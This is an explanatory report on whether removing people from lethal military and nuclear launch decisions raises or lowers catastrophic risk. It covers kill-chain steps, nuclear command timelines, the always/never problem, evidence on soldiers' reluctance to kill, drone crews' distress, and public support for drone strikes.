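# Human Control of Lethal Military Decisions: Does Removing People Reduce or Increase the Risk of Catastrophe?

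## What it means to have a person in the decision

Human control of lethal military decisions is the part that people play in choosing what a weapon attacks and in giving, withholding or cancelling the order to attack. Armed forces began automating parts of this work well before the current wave of artificial intelligence. The US military has fielded weapons that can complete an attack by themselves once a person has fired them, according to the defence think tank CNAS (2021). By contrast, a national leader or group of leaders makes the decision to use nuclear weapons in every known case, according to Lin in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Armed forces could still hand many steps between these two extremes to machines, and the dispute is about whether doing so would make catastrophe more or less likely.

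In this dispute, catastrophic risk means the risk of nuclear war, or of a conventional war or mass killing on a scale that states did not intend or could not stop. A missile that hits the wrong house is a grave wrong, but it adds to catastrophic risk only if it could lead to violence on that scale.

One argument is that removing people from the decision removes a useful delay. A person who must order a killing may hesitate or ask for a second look at the radar, and in that time a rival can back down or an error can surface. A machine that spares people the burden of deciding also removes that delay. *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, presents a scenario in which leaders use AI to escape the judgment of history. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) expects that for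 nuclear forces, the dangers of much faster decisions and reduced human involvement will outweigh the benefits.

The opposing view is that frightened, tired or badly informed people are a poor safeguard, and that automation in the right place would prevent some of their mistakes. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), that automated targeting can let conventional weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". For nuclear weapons, the hope is that automation would improve early warning, which Shanahan also acknowledges as a possible benefit.

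Removing people could reduce the risk of catastrophe in one part of a decision and increase it in another. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision itself, so the current debate is about the steps around it.

### The steps of a lethal decision

Military writers call the sequence that ends in an attack a "kill chain". It helps to split it into seven steps. A sensor detects something. A person or machine identifies it, assesses how dangerous it is, and decides what to do. A person with the power to do so authorises the attack, a weapon or crew executes it, and it may be possible to stop the attack for a while afterwards. The table shows these steps for a warship defending itself against incoming missiles and for the American response to a warning of Russian nuclear missiles. The nuclear column follows the minute-by-minute reconstruction in *The U.S. Nuclear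 Launch Decision Process* by Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer.

| Step | Ship's air defence in automatic mode | US response to a nuclear missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar picks up an object closing on the ship | Satellites register the heat of the rockets about 1 minute after launch |
| Identify | Software separates missiles from other objects by speed, height and course | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat at minute 4; ground radars pick up the missiles at minutes 10 to 15 |
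| Assess | Software ranks the threats by urgency | Computers predict where the missiles will land; a commander briefs the president on options and likely casualties |
| Decide | Software applies firing rules that people set beforehand | The president chooses a response by about minute 17 |
| Authorise | The commander did this earlier, by switching the mode on | The president proves his identity with codes, and the Pentagon sends the order |
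| Execute | The ship's guns or missiles fire | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and launch from about minute 22 |
| Stop | An operator can break off the engagement | Nobody can recall a missile in flight |

On a ship under missile attack, machines can do everything between detection and firing, because a missile flying at about the speed of sound covers some 20 kilometres in a minute and several may arrive together. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they select objects and not people as their targets. A person still makes a decision in these cases, but it covers a whole category of targets and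 is made before any of them has appeared.

Automation is mostly in the early steps of the nuclear sequence. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and people judging what the signals mean. People also carry out nearly every later step, but some of them have very little to decide, which affects how much their presence is worth.

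### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control refer to a "loop". With a human in the loop, a machine may prepare an attack, but the attack goes ahead only if a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine attacks by itself and nobody can stop it in time.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, according to a report on United Nations talks by the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The ship's defences in automatic mode fit the definition even though an operator is watching them, and the Pentagon's directive accordingly counts supervised weapons as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service equates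 the term with "human out of the loop" and classes supervised weapons separately. This difference is probably part of why the Service describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, while CNAS finds that the United States long ago fielded weapons that automate every function of an engagement. States have not agreed on a definition. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) treats the confusion as a practical problem for the Pentagon's effort to put AI into weapons.

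The term "in the loop" is also imprecise. The nearest American category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular group, such as a formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The category also includes homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Their crews rely on tactics and procedure to make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the intended target. A human can therefore be in the loop without seeing what the weapon hits.

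A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or options to a person who then decides; it does not fire weapons itself. The Pentagon's directive exempts systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends seems to fall outside its review, even if the person relies heavily on the recommendation. Other guidance covers such tools, with mixed results. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and help with tactical decisions. Officials on three of the 10 projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

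### What the label leaves open

The term "human in the loop" describes where a person sits in the decision sequence, but not what they know, how long they have to decide or whether they can refuse. Too little knowledge, time or power to refuse can each make the person's role worthless.

A person can make a decision without knowing that the information behind it is false or that AI helped produce it. In spring 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons, and American forces came close to boarding it. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes the account to the Pentagon and quotes a defence analyst, Justin Lynch, as saying that the report's author had apparently used a chatbot. People would have ordered and carried out the boarding based on false information, with no autonomous weapon involved.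 Shanahan fears a less visible version of this problem in nuclear command, where a leader might not know that AI had shaped the information in front of them because it was used elsewhere, in an intelligence or surveillance system.

An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike and one with an afternoon are both in the loop, but the first can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows.

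In Blair's sequence, the crew of a nuclear missile silo has about two minutes to check the launch order's authentication codes and prepare the missiles. The procedure requires them to establish that the order is genuine, but not to judge whether it is wise or based on a false warning. Any of them might still refuse, but only by breaking the rules, so refusal is not a safeguard that the procedure provides.

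American policy on conventional weapons is even less strict. It requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. That does not have to mean a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A commander can satisfy the policy by studying the conditions and deciding to deploy a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

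### How nuclear command works

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which have to keep working during and after an attack.

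Warning of a missile attack comes from satellites, which detect the infrared glow of rocket engines in the first minutes of flight, and from ground radars, which later detect the missiles themselves. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical signals, a fault that affects one sensor should not affect the other. The order of events weakens this protection, because in Blair's timeline the commander of US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, briefs the president at minutes 9 to 10, and the ground radars report between minutes 10 and 15. A president could therefore begin weighing a nuclear response on satellite evidence alone.

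The decision is hurried because a missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. American land-based missiles sit in fixed silos that an attacker can target. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. American officials use "launch under attack" for much the same option. A passage in a 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, describes a "fire on warning" doctrine as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles (National Security Archive, 2019). According to a critique from the Carter administration, a president could decide within a few minutes, but policy should not require it.

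The alternative is a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by forces that survive the attack. It would come mainly from submarines, because an enemy cannot easily find them. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing at minute 35 or later, after Russian warheads have landed. The president's deadline therefore comes from the missiles in silos and from the fear that the first explosions would wreck the command system that has to carry his order.

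Blair estimates that the president would have about seven minutes to decide, from minute 10 to minute 17, with updates arriving throughout. The Congressional Research Service, in its briefing on the authority to launch nuclear forces, reports estimates of less than ten minutes. An interactive timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) shows two or three minutes at best for weighing options, and a separate NTI brief quotes a figure of twelve at most. The figures probably differ because the sources disagree about which minutes count as deciding and which as listening. All of them assume a large attack on the United States and a president who wants to fire before it lands. Leaders might have days in a war that escalates slowly.

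A US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, even if the United States would be the first to use them. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must obey only lawful orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Up to a dozen senior advisers may join the emergency call. In Blair's account, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, says nothing unless the president asks for his opinion.

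At every level below the president, at least two people must act together to use a nuclear weapon, according to the website PolicyRisk's description of the two-person rule. In a launch control centre, according to Warrior Maven, two officers take their keys from separate lock-boxes and turn them at the same time. The weapons also have electronic locks, which the United States introduced in the 1960s out of concern that a commander in the field might act alone. These measures guard against a launch that the president has not ordered, but not against a mistaken order from the president.

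### Always and never

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never go off otherwise. Specialists call the tension between these two requirements the always/never problem. Lin assigns both to the same human chain of command, which has to deliver a valid order to the launchers and block everything else.

Each added person who must consent to a launch makes it less likely that a bad order succeeds (the "never" failure) but more likely that a valid order fails (the "always" failure). Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person wrongly allows one bad order in ten and wrongly blocks one valid order in twenty. With one such person, 10% of bad orders succeed and 5% of valid orders fail. If two people must consent and they judge independently, bad orders succeed 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and valid orders fail 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time.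 With three people, the figures are 0.1% and about 14%. In general, if each person allows a bad order with probability *p* and blocks a valid one with probability *q*, then *n* people judging independently allow bad orders with probability *p*ⁿ and block valid ones with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which rises with each added person unless *q* is zero.

Engineers who worry about "always" instead add spare routes, so that any surviving command post can send the order. With the same numbers and two routes that can each send the order alone, valid orders fail only 0.25% of the time, but bad orders get through 19% of the time. The United States has several such backups. Blair writes that he knew of an exercise in which one of them, Strategic Command, mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

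How much a second person helps depends heavily on whether the two people err independently. Two officers in a launch centre are a strong check on each other's sanity or loyalty, since both are unlikely to turn rogue on the same night, but they are hardly any check on a false warning, because both receive the same authenticated order from a president who believed the warning. If two people always err together, the second veto changes neither figure. This is one reason to study the false alarms of the Cold War and ask whether the people who doubted a warning had information that the machines lacked.

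An "always" failure can also lead to catastrophe, though less directly. A rival that believes retaliation would not arrive has less reason to hold back. Shanahan makes this argument about AI that could reliably find submarines or mobile missile launchers, arguing that a state that doubts its forces would survive has more reason to strike early, and so does the state that can find them.

The risk of allowing time for a veto therefore depends on whether the forces involved can survive the delay. In Blair's timeline, the silo missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. A further approval that took five minutes could mean losing many of those missiles. The same delay would barely affect a submarine at sea, so long as someone could still send it the order. A ship under missile attack has no such margin, and the Pentagon's directive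 openly accepts some risk of unintended attacks. It defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels", not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

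## The emotional burden of killing, and whether it restrains

The idea that people restrain killing depends partly on a claim about emotion. People find killing hard to do and hard to live with, so they may hold back where a machine would not. Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls emotions "an important check on violence". She cites the philosopher McMahan's view that soldiers should always feel deep inhibitions about attacking civilians. The same reasoning could apply to an officer ordered to launch nuclear missiles.

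The argument has four steps:

1. Killing places an emotional burden on the person who decides to do it.
2. Because of the burden, people hesitate and sometimes refuse.
3. Armed forces treat hesitation as a defect and use machines to get rid of it.
4. Some wrongful or mistaken attacks that a person would have stopped then go ahead.

Three of the questions are empirical: whether killing is a burden, whether the burden makes people hesitate, and whether armed forces remove that hesitation through automation. The conclusion is partly moral because it requires a judgment about which attacks are wrongful. The argument also has an unstated moral premise, that soldiers should carry the burden for the sake of the people they might otherwise kill. Someone could accept all four steps and still think this premise asks too much of soldiers.

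Hesitation is a useful check only if people hesitate more over mistaken orders than over justified ones. Suppose an officer refuses one order in five regardless of its merits. He stops 20% of mistaken attacks and 20% of justified ones, and a rule that cancelled every fifth order would do just as well. If he instead refuses 60% of mistaken orders and 5% of justified ones, his hesitation is a better check than that rule. Evidence that people find killing hard is therefore not enough to show that hesitation helps, because they must also find wrongful killing harder than justified killing.

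### Soldiers who did not fire

The best-known evidence of reluctance to kill is probably wrong. S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian of the Second World War, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that on average no more than 15% of the men in an infantry company fired at the enemy during a battle, rising to about 25% in the most aggressive companies. He said he had learned this by interviewing companies as a group soon after they fought. He thought the men had grown up with a moral code that forbade killing, and that the fear of killing stopped more of them than the fear of death did.

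The historian Roger Spiller examined Marshall's records in the 1980s and found no sign that he had ever counted who fired. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews did not remember him asking about it. Spiller concluded that Marshall appeared to have made up the systematic data collection. Soldiers also hold their fire for reasons unrelated to conscience, such as having no visible target or not wanting to give away their position.

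Even if Marshall's figure were accurate, his riflemen would be a poor example of a safeguard. They were facing armed enemies in a war that most people consider just, so their reluctance to fire would mainly have prevented lawful killing. Marshall saw it as a problem and recommended training that would make men fire more readily. He later reported that more than half fired in Korea, but that figure deserves the same suspicion as the first.

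### Distance and the moral buffer

If a person's reluctance to kill depends on being close to the victim, technology can weaken it without replacing the person. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, described this effect in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004). She used the term "moral buffer" for a device or procedure that puts psychological distance between people and the harm they do, so that they feel less responsible for it.

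Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes several ways a weapon's controls can have this effect. The operator may be more than 1,000 miles from the target and see it only on a screen, if at all. The task may be a small part of a larger operation whose purpose the operator barely understands. Operators may also start to hold the computer responsible. Cummings cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who tended to blame the computer partly for its errors even though they understood what computers were. She also describes a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, and worried that such features made planning an attack feel like playing a game.

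Cummings's account of the effect of distance relies partly on the psychologist Dave Grossman, who argues that resistance to killing is highest in hand-to-hand fighting and lowest among bomber and artillery crews. He says there are almost no cases of people refusing to fire from far away. His work draws heavily on Marshall, so it does not independently support the idea of a natural reluctance to kill. Crews who fire from a distance may also refuse less often because they are in less danger or know less about whom they are hitting.

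Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s are better evidence. An experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a man who was actually an actor and received none. Volunteers were much more likely to refuse when they were close to the man. Milgram reports that 35% refused at some point to go on when the man was out of sight in another room, compared with 60% when he was in the same room and 70% when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. Cummings instead gives 70% as the figure for volunteers who could see him.

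Milgram's volunteers are also more relevant than Marshall's riflemen because they were refusing an order nobody should have obeyed. His results support the claim that distance can remove a check on wrongful harm. They also show that the check is weak, since 30% of the volunteers went on to the highest shock even when they had to hold the victim's hand down.

### What drone crews report

Drone crews are a test of whether distance removes the emotional burden of killing. They can kill people thousands of kilometres away and go home after their shift, but they may have watched the target for days beforehand, and they often see the results of the strike in detail.

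A minority of crew members report serious symptoms. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time through their equipment. Of these, 6.15% met the symptom criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). An earlier Air Force survey of 1,084 drone operators found a PTSD rate of 4.3%, well below the 10–18% usual among troops returning from deployment.

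Results from other forces are similarly mixed. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, cites a rate of 8.2% within 24 months among US Army drone operators. For *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) questioned 41 Israeli operators, 78% of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Their average depression and anxiety scores were below the diagnostic cut-offs.

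These figures do not show whether remote killing is less distressing than killing at close range. Xue and colleagues say in one place that drone operators have as much PTSD as some combat troops, and in another that they have less. They suggest that operators may hide symptoms because of stigma, or may not qualify for a diagnosis because their own lives were never in danger. They also accept that distance may protect operators from some of the horrors of combat.

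PTSD is only a rough measure of guilt. Moral injury is closer to the burden in the argument. It is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. Xue and colleagues report more guilt and shame among crews who carry out strikes than among those who only watch, although the two groups may not differ in diagnosed PTSD.

Many soldiers experience events that could cause moral injury, but far fewer may develop it. In the meta-analysis *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, 59% of armed forces personnel had experienced such an event. For *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, Nilsson, Ohlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,940 Swedish veterans, none of them drone crews. About a quarter had faced a morally challenging event, but only eight people met the cut-off for moral injury.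 Only a third of the veterans they approached replied, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Drone crews' distress seems to depend partly on whom they kill. In the Air Force study, people who had seen more events in which bystanders died were more likely to have PTSD symptoms, and so were those who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. This suggests the burden is heavier for the killings that a safeguard ought to prevent. But the burden corresponds only loosely to those killings, because people can also suffer moral injury after following the rules of engagement, as *The role of measurement in moral injury care* points out.

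Distress after a strike does not show that anyone held back before it, which is the larger gap in this evidence. The burden restrains only people who expect it and have the time and authority to act on that expectation. Xue and colleagues mention delayed decisions among drone crews but attribute them to the pressure of deciding quickly, not to conscience.

### Replacing crews who refuse

The 1983 film *WarGames* dramatizes the argument's third step. In the opening scene, two US Air Force officers in an underground launch centre receive an order to fire their missiles. The senior officer wants to speak to someone on the telephone before he kills millions of people, and he refuses to turn his key even when his partner points a pistol at him. The order turns out to be a drill, which 22% of the commanders fail. An engineer then persuades the government to replace the crews with a computer, which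 later comes close to starting a nuclear war.

The 22% figure comes from a scriptwriter. Blair (2020) describes in *Loose Cannons* how a real crew responded. He was on duty in a Montana launch centre around midnight, at the height of the Cold War, when the Pentagon ordered his crew to get ready to fire. The two men opened their safe, took out the launch keys and the codes for checking an order, and strapped themselves into their chairs. They were only ordered to prepare, so the account does not show what they would have done if ordered to launch.

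Even if 22% of real commanders refused to launch, they would not be a very good safeguard. Crews check only whether an order is genuine, so refusals would hold back as many missiles in a justified launch as in a mistaken one. The remaining crews would still fire enough missiles to cause a catastrophe. Refusal has even less effect in the American system, where launch commands from two of a squadron's five crews are enough to fire all 50 of its missiles. The other three crews could not prevent the launch just by refusing. An emotional burden on launch crews therefore does little to prevent nuclear war. It would have to fall on someone who can stop the whole attack, which in the United States means the president.

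### Fisher's volunteer

In the March 1981 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who specialised in negotiation, proposed a way to place the emotional burden of killing on the president. *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the passage. Fisher noted that an officer follows the president with a briefcase containing the launch codes, and that the president could order a nuclear war in jargon that distanced him from what the order meant. He suggested putting the code in a capsule next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher's knife. To get the code, the president would have to kill the volunteer with his own hands.

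Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were appalled. They told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement and that he might never push the button.

Fisher would presumably reply that the president's judgement is already distorted. People often fail to feel more concern as the number of victims rises, which psychologists call "psychic numbing". *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which numbing and other biases increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with punitive attitudes. If presidents respond in the same way, making one death vivid could correct that distortion. But the participants were members of the public considering imaginary strikes, and presidents may behave differently when the decision is real.

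The Pentagon's objection is still serious. The president would have to kill an innocent volunteer whether a warning was genuine or false, so the burden, like any other added veto, would hinder justified retaliation as well as mistaken launches and might embolden a rival. It would also do least to restrain a president who did not mind using the knife. Fisher's proposal makes most sense when a president is considering starting a nuclear war, because there is time to think and holding back does not mean losing the chance to retaliate.

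Wellerstein compares Fisher's proposal with one by the physicist Owen Chamberlain, who suggested in the mid-1980s that 200 leading people in each superpower should each send a relative to live in the other. Chamberlain's scheme would restrain leaders through fear for their families, while Fisher's relies on the horror of killing someone. Whether leaders fight more readily when their own side is safe is a separate question from whether killing weighs on them.

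### The case for machines without anger

Emotions also cause atrocities. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that soldiers commit many war crimes out of fear, anger, frustration or a desire for revenge, and that a machine need not have these feelings. Because a robot also doesn't need to protect itself, it could wait to see what a man is reaching for, where a soldier might shoot in case it is a gun. Arkin concludes that well-designed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

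He based this partly on a US Army mental health survey in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved to be treated with dignity and respect. Those with high levels of anger were roughly twice as likely as others to report mistreating civilians.

Wilson, who wants to keep emotion in military decisions, accepts that it can lead to revenge killings. Arkin's strongest critics also accept much of his account of soldiers. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) call this pessimistic picture of people at war "not incorrect" but too narrow. They also note that nearly half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan happened because people misidentified their targets.

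Arkin compares existing soldiers with robots that he hoped engineers would build. His argument is also stronger for crimes that soldiers commit in anger than for crimes that their commanders order. A robot that follows the laws of war would not avenge a dead friend, but a robot would also not object if its commander told it that everyone in a district was an enemy. Arkin proposed software, an "ethical governor", to block unlawful attacks, but a government planning a massacre could remove it or change its rules. Crimes committed in anger against orders are usually smaller in scale than killings organised by a state, so Arkin's robots might reduce the number of war crimes but leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged or even increase it.

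### What states owe their soldiers

Another argument for autonomous weapons is based on the soldier's interests. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended drones by arguing that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, though he thought that other objections to autonomous weapons outweighed this duty. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen extends the duty to the risk of psychological harm and guilt. He argues that if an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war as well as the average system with a person in the loop, a state has strong reasons to use it and spare its soldiers that harm and guilt. Renic and Schwarz quote other supporters, Cappuccio and colleagues, who think that autonomous weapons can relieve soldiers of the burden even if the AI cannot solve complex ethical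 puzzles.

Riesen argues, in part, that dividing blame among many people is better than putting it all on one. He compares a commander who orders a drone strike alone with a panel of 11 people who vote on it. Even if both would make the same wrong decision, he argues that the panel is preferable, because the badness of being to blame grows faster than the amount of blame, as he thinks is also true of pain. For example, if the badness rises with the square of the blame, it is 1 when one person carries all the blame, but totals 11 × (1/11)², or about 0.09, when 11 people share it equally.

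If blame restrains people, the same arithmetic is a problem for his argument. A commander who holds back because he expects to feel guilty has less reason to when his share of the blame is one eleventh. Riesen acknowledges that spreading responsibility might make drone pilots kill unjustly more often, but he points out that it cannot affect how a machine behaves. People still decide where to send the machine and whom to count as a target, though, and they would expect to feel less guilt.

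Riesen hopes that guilt will move up to governments and arms companies along with the responsibility. If it does, the people with the most power to prevent a wrongful war will feel more of it, and relieving soldiers may do little harm. If guilt instead weakens as more people share it, soldiers will still be relieved, but people might die whom a more burdened commander would have spared.

### Killing without passion

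Renic and Schwarz reply to Arkin that calm, organised killing has its own record of atrocity. Their examples include the Second Boer War, when the British army ran its drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot, counted a weekly "bag" and cleared civilians from the land. Another is the Nazi camps, where guards sorted prisoners with coloured triangles. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead. Soldiers often treated anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes as a possible enemy, so this measure gave them a reason to kill civilians.

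Renic and Schwarz use three processes, identified by the psychologist Herbert Kelman in 1973, to explain how ordinary people take part in such killing. In authorisation, people feel less need to make their own moral judgement because someone with authority has approved the killing. In routinisation, the work is broken into procedures, so people concentrate on doing each task properly and forget what it is for. In dehumanisation, people stop seeing the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three, because operators defer to a machine that seems objective, divide the work among many people, and see the target as a pattern in data. Obama said something similar about the American drone programme, whose machinery he thought had become "too easy".

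Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, adds that the damage could build up over time. Soldiers learn restraint by practising it, so if an army leaves its targeting decisions to machines, its soldiers may forget how to make them, which he calls "moral deskilling". If he is right, an army that later brought people back into these decisions might find that they had lost the judgement it wanted from them.

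But people took part in all of the historical killing that Renic and Schwarz describe, and usually did it directly. Güneysu's main example has the same problem. In American "signature strikes", crews attacked people because their behaviour matched a pattern, often without knowing their identities. A pilot made the final decision and other people watched the video, yet Güneysu considers the humanitarian results disastrous. These cases are good evidence that organisations can weaken people's moral restraint, but weaker evidence that a machine would do worse than people who have already lost it.

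The Nazi case comes closest to the four-step argument. SS units first murdered Jews in the occupied Soviet Union mainly by shooting them, and some of the killers broke down under the strain. Their commanders treated this as a problem to fix and looked for methods that would be easier on the men, which was one reason the Nazis turned to gas. But the strain had not stopped the shootings, which had already killed hundreds of thousands of people. The gas chambers went on to kill millions. Renic and Schwarz do not claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to this. With a fully automated system, however, a government planning mass murder would no longer need to find, pressure and replace so many killers.

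### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam (347 by the US Army's count, 504 according to the memorial at the site). Both sides can find support in the massacre. The soldiers' company had lost men to mines and booby traps in the previous weeks, and many wanted revenge, as Arkin's account of atrocities would predict. Their superiors had also told them that civilians would have left for market before they arrived, so anyone still there would be the enemy. The army first reported a victory with 128 enemy dead, although the soldiers had captured only three weapons. This fits Renic and Schwarz's account of official approval and body counts.

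The emotional burden of killing did not protect the villagers. Some soldiers refused to shoot, but others shot instead. One man wept but kept firing into a group of women and children.

A helicopter crew did intervene. The pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw the bodies from the air and landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers who were trying to hide. He told his gunners, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn, to fire on the Americans if they began shooting at the villagers, and he called in other helicopters to fly the group out. The crew also rescued a child from a ditch full of corpses. Thompson reported the killing to his superiors, and an order to stop reached the company soon afterwards.

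Thompson's crew saw the massacre from further away than the men committing it, but the distance did not dull their horror. Unlike the reluctant soldiers, they were outside the company's chain of command, had not spent weeks losing friends alongside it, and had machine guns and a radio. This put them in a position to act on their horror and stop some of the killing.

A robot would have spared the village if it reliably recognised civilians and refused to shoot them. If it had acted on the briefing instead, it would have treated everyone there as the enemy and killed them without anger or tears. Thompson could not have stopped it by threatening to shoot. He would have had to destroy it or reach someone who could switch it off.

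## Whether leaders use force more readily when no one on their side is at risk

One of the worst consequences a leader faces when deciding to fight is the death of the country's own soldiers. If machines replace those soldiers, leaders may start fights they would otherwise have avoided, or keep fighting for longer. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because the state that owns them thinks it is taking less risk.

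Critics of drones say there is a moral hazard if leaders use force more readily when no one on their side is at risk. The term comes from insurance, where people who are covered may take less care because someone else pays for the damage. In a drone war, the people harmed are mostly those who live where the missiles land.

Machines could in several ways make it easier for a leader to use force. Most directly, no crew dies and no captured pilot appears on enemy television. Public opinion may matter less, since voters who lose nobody have less reason to object. The leader may also feel less responsible, regardless of public opinion. A president who sends only machines will never have to write to a dead pilot's parents, and so may think less hard about the decision.

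### Why a cheaper war could be a likelier one

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) explains the basic logic using a standard theory that treats war as a failure of bargaining. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 units, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each of them 20. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each state, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. If drones cut one state's costs to 5, fighting is worth 45 to it, and it will reject offers between 30 and 45 that it would once have accepted. A deal is still possible, but fewer divisions are acceptable to both states, so misjudging what the other will accept is more likely to lead to war.

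Pilots' deaths are only part of a country's losses in a war, however, and may be a small part against a rival that can sink ships or bomb cities. The theory therefore predicts the largest effect against opponents who cannot hit back, such as the militant groups that the United States has attacked with drones since 2002. Such small wars kill many people but rarely risk becoming catastrophic.

A lower threshold for using force is not always worse. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States was reluctant to intervene against the genocide in Rwanda the following year. Fear of casualties, like a launch officer's hesitation, can prevent justified uses of force as well as reckless ones.

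### Public support for drone strikes

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) tested whether the means of attack affects public support for using force. More than 3,000 Americans recruited online each read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned US attack in Yemen. The stories varied the means (drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops) and the purpose (fighting terrorists, restraining a hostile state, stopping mass killing or protecting a friendly government from overthrow). Drones had more support than ground troops for every purpose, but the gap was small, about the same as the gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that it could matter when the public was almost evenly divided but would not make an unpopular war popular.

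For their 2018 book, they tested the terrorism story on a representative sample of 1,000 adults and another 1,202 people recruited online. After they adjusted for characteristics such as age and party, the odds that a reader in the representative sample gave the attack the strongest support were 28% lower when the story involved ground troops instead of drones. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the share of readers giving the strongest support fell by less than 28%. For example, if 50% gave it to the drone attack, about 42% would give it to the ground attack. Without the adjustments, the difference was smaller and statistically weak.

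Drones had no significant advantage over crewed aircraft in either sample. Walsh and Schulzke think this is because Americans already regard air strikes as safe for their pilots, few of whom have died in recent wars. If they are right, removing the pilot changes little politically until the United States fights an enemy that can shoot its planes down.

They also tested the moral-hazard argument directly. Participants read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, and half of them learned that alternatives to an American attack, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, were likely to work. Good alternatives reduced the odds of stronger support by roughly half for a drone strike, 37% for crewed aircraft and 55% for ground troops. If drones made people careless about using force, the alternatives should not have affected support for a drone strike.

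Even the small preference for drones over ground troops may come partly from the design of the experiments. Governments choose weapons to suit the situation, so participants who read about a drone attack may imagine a different conflict from those who read about paratroopers. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three further experiments in which participants believed that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support for the two attacks no longer differed.

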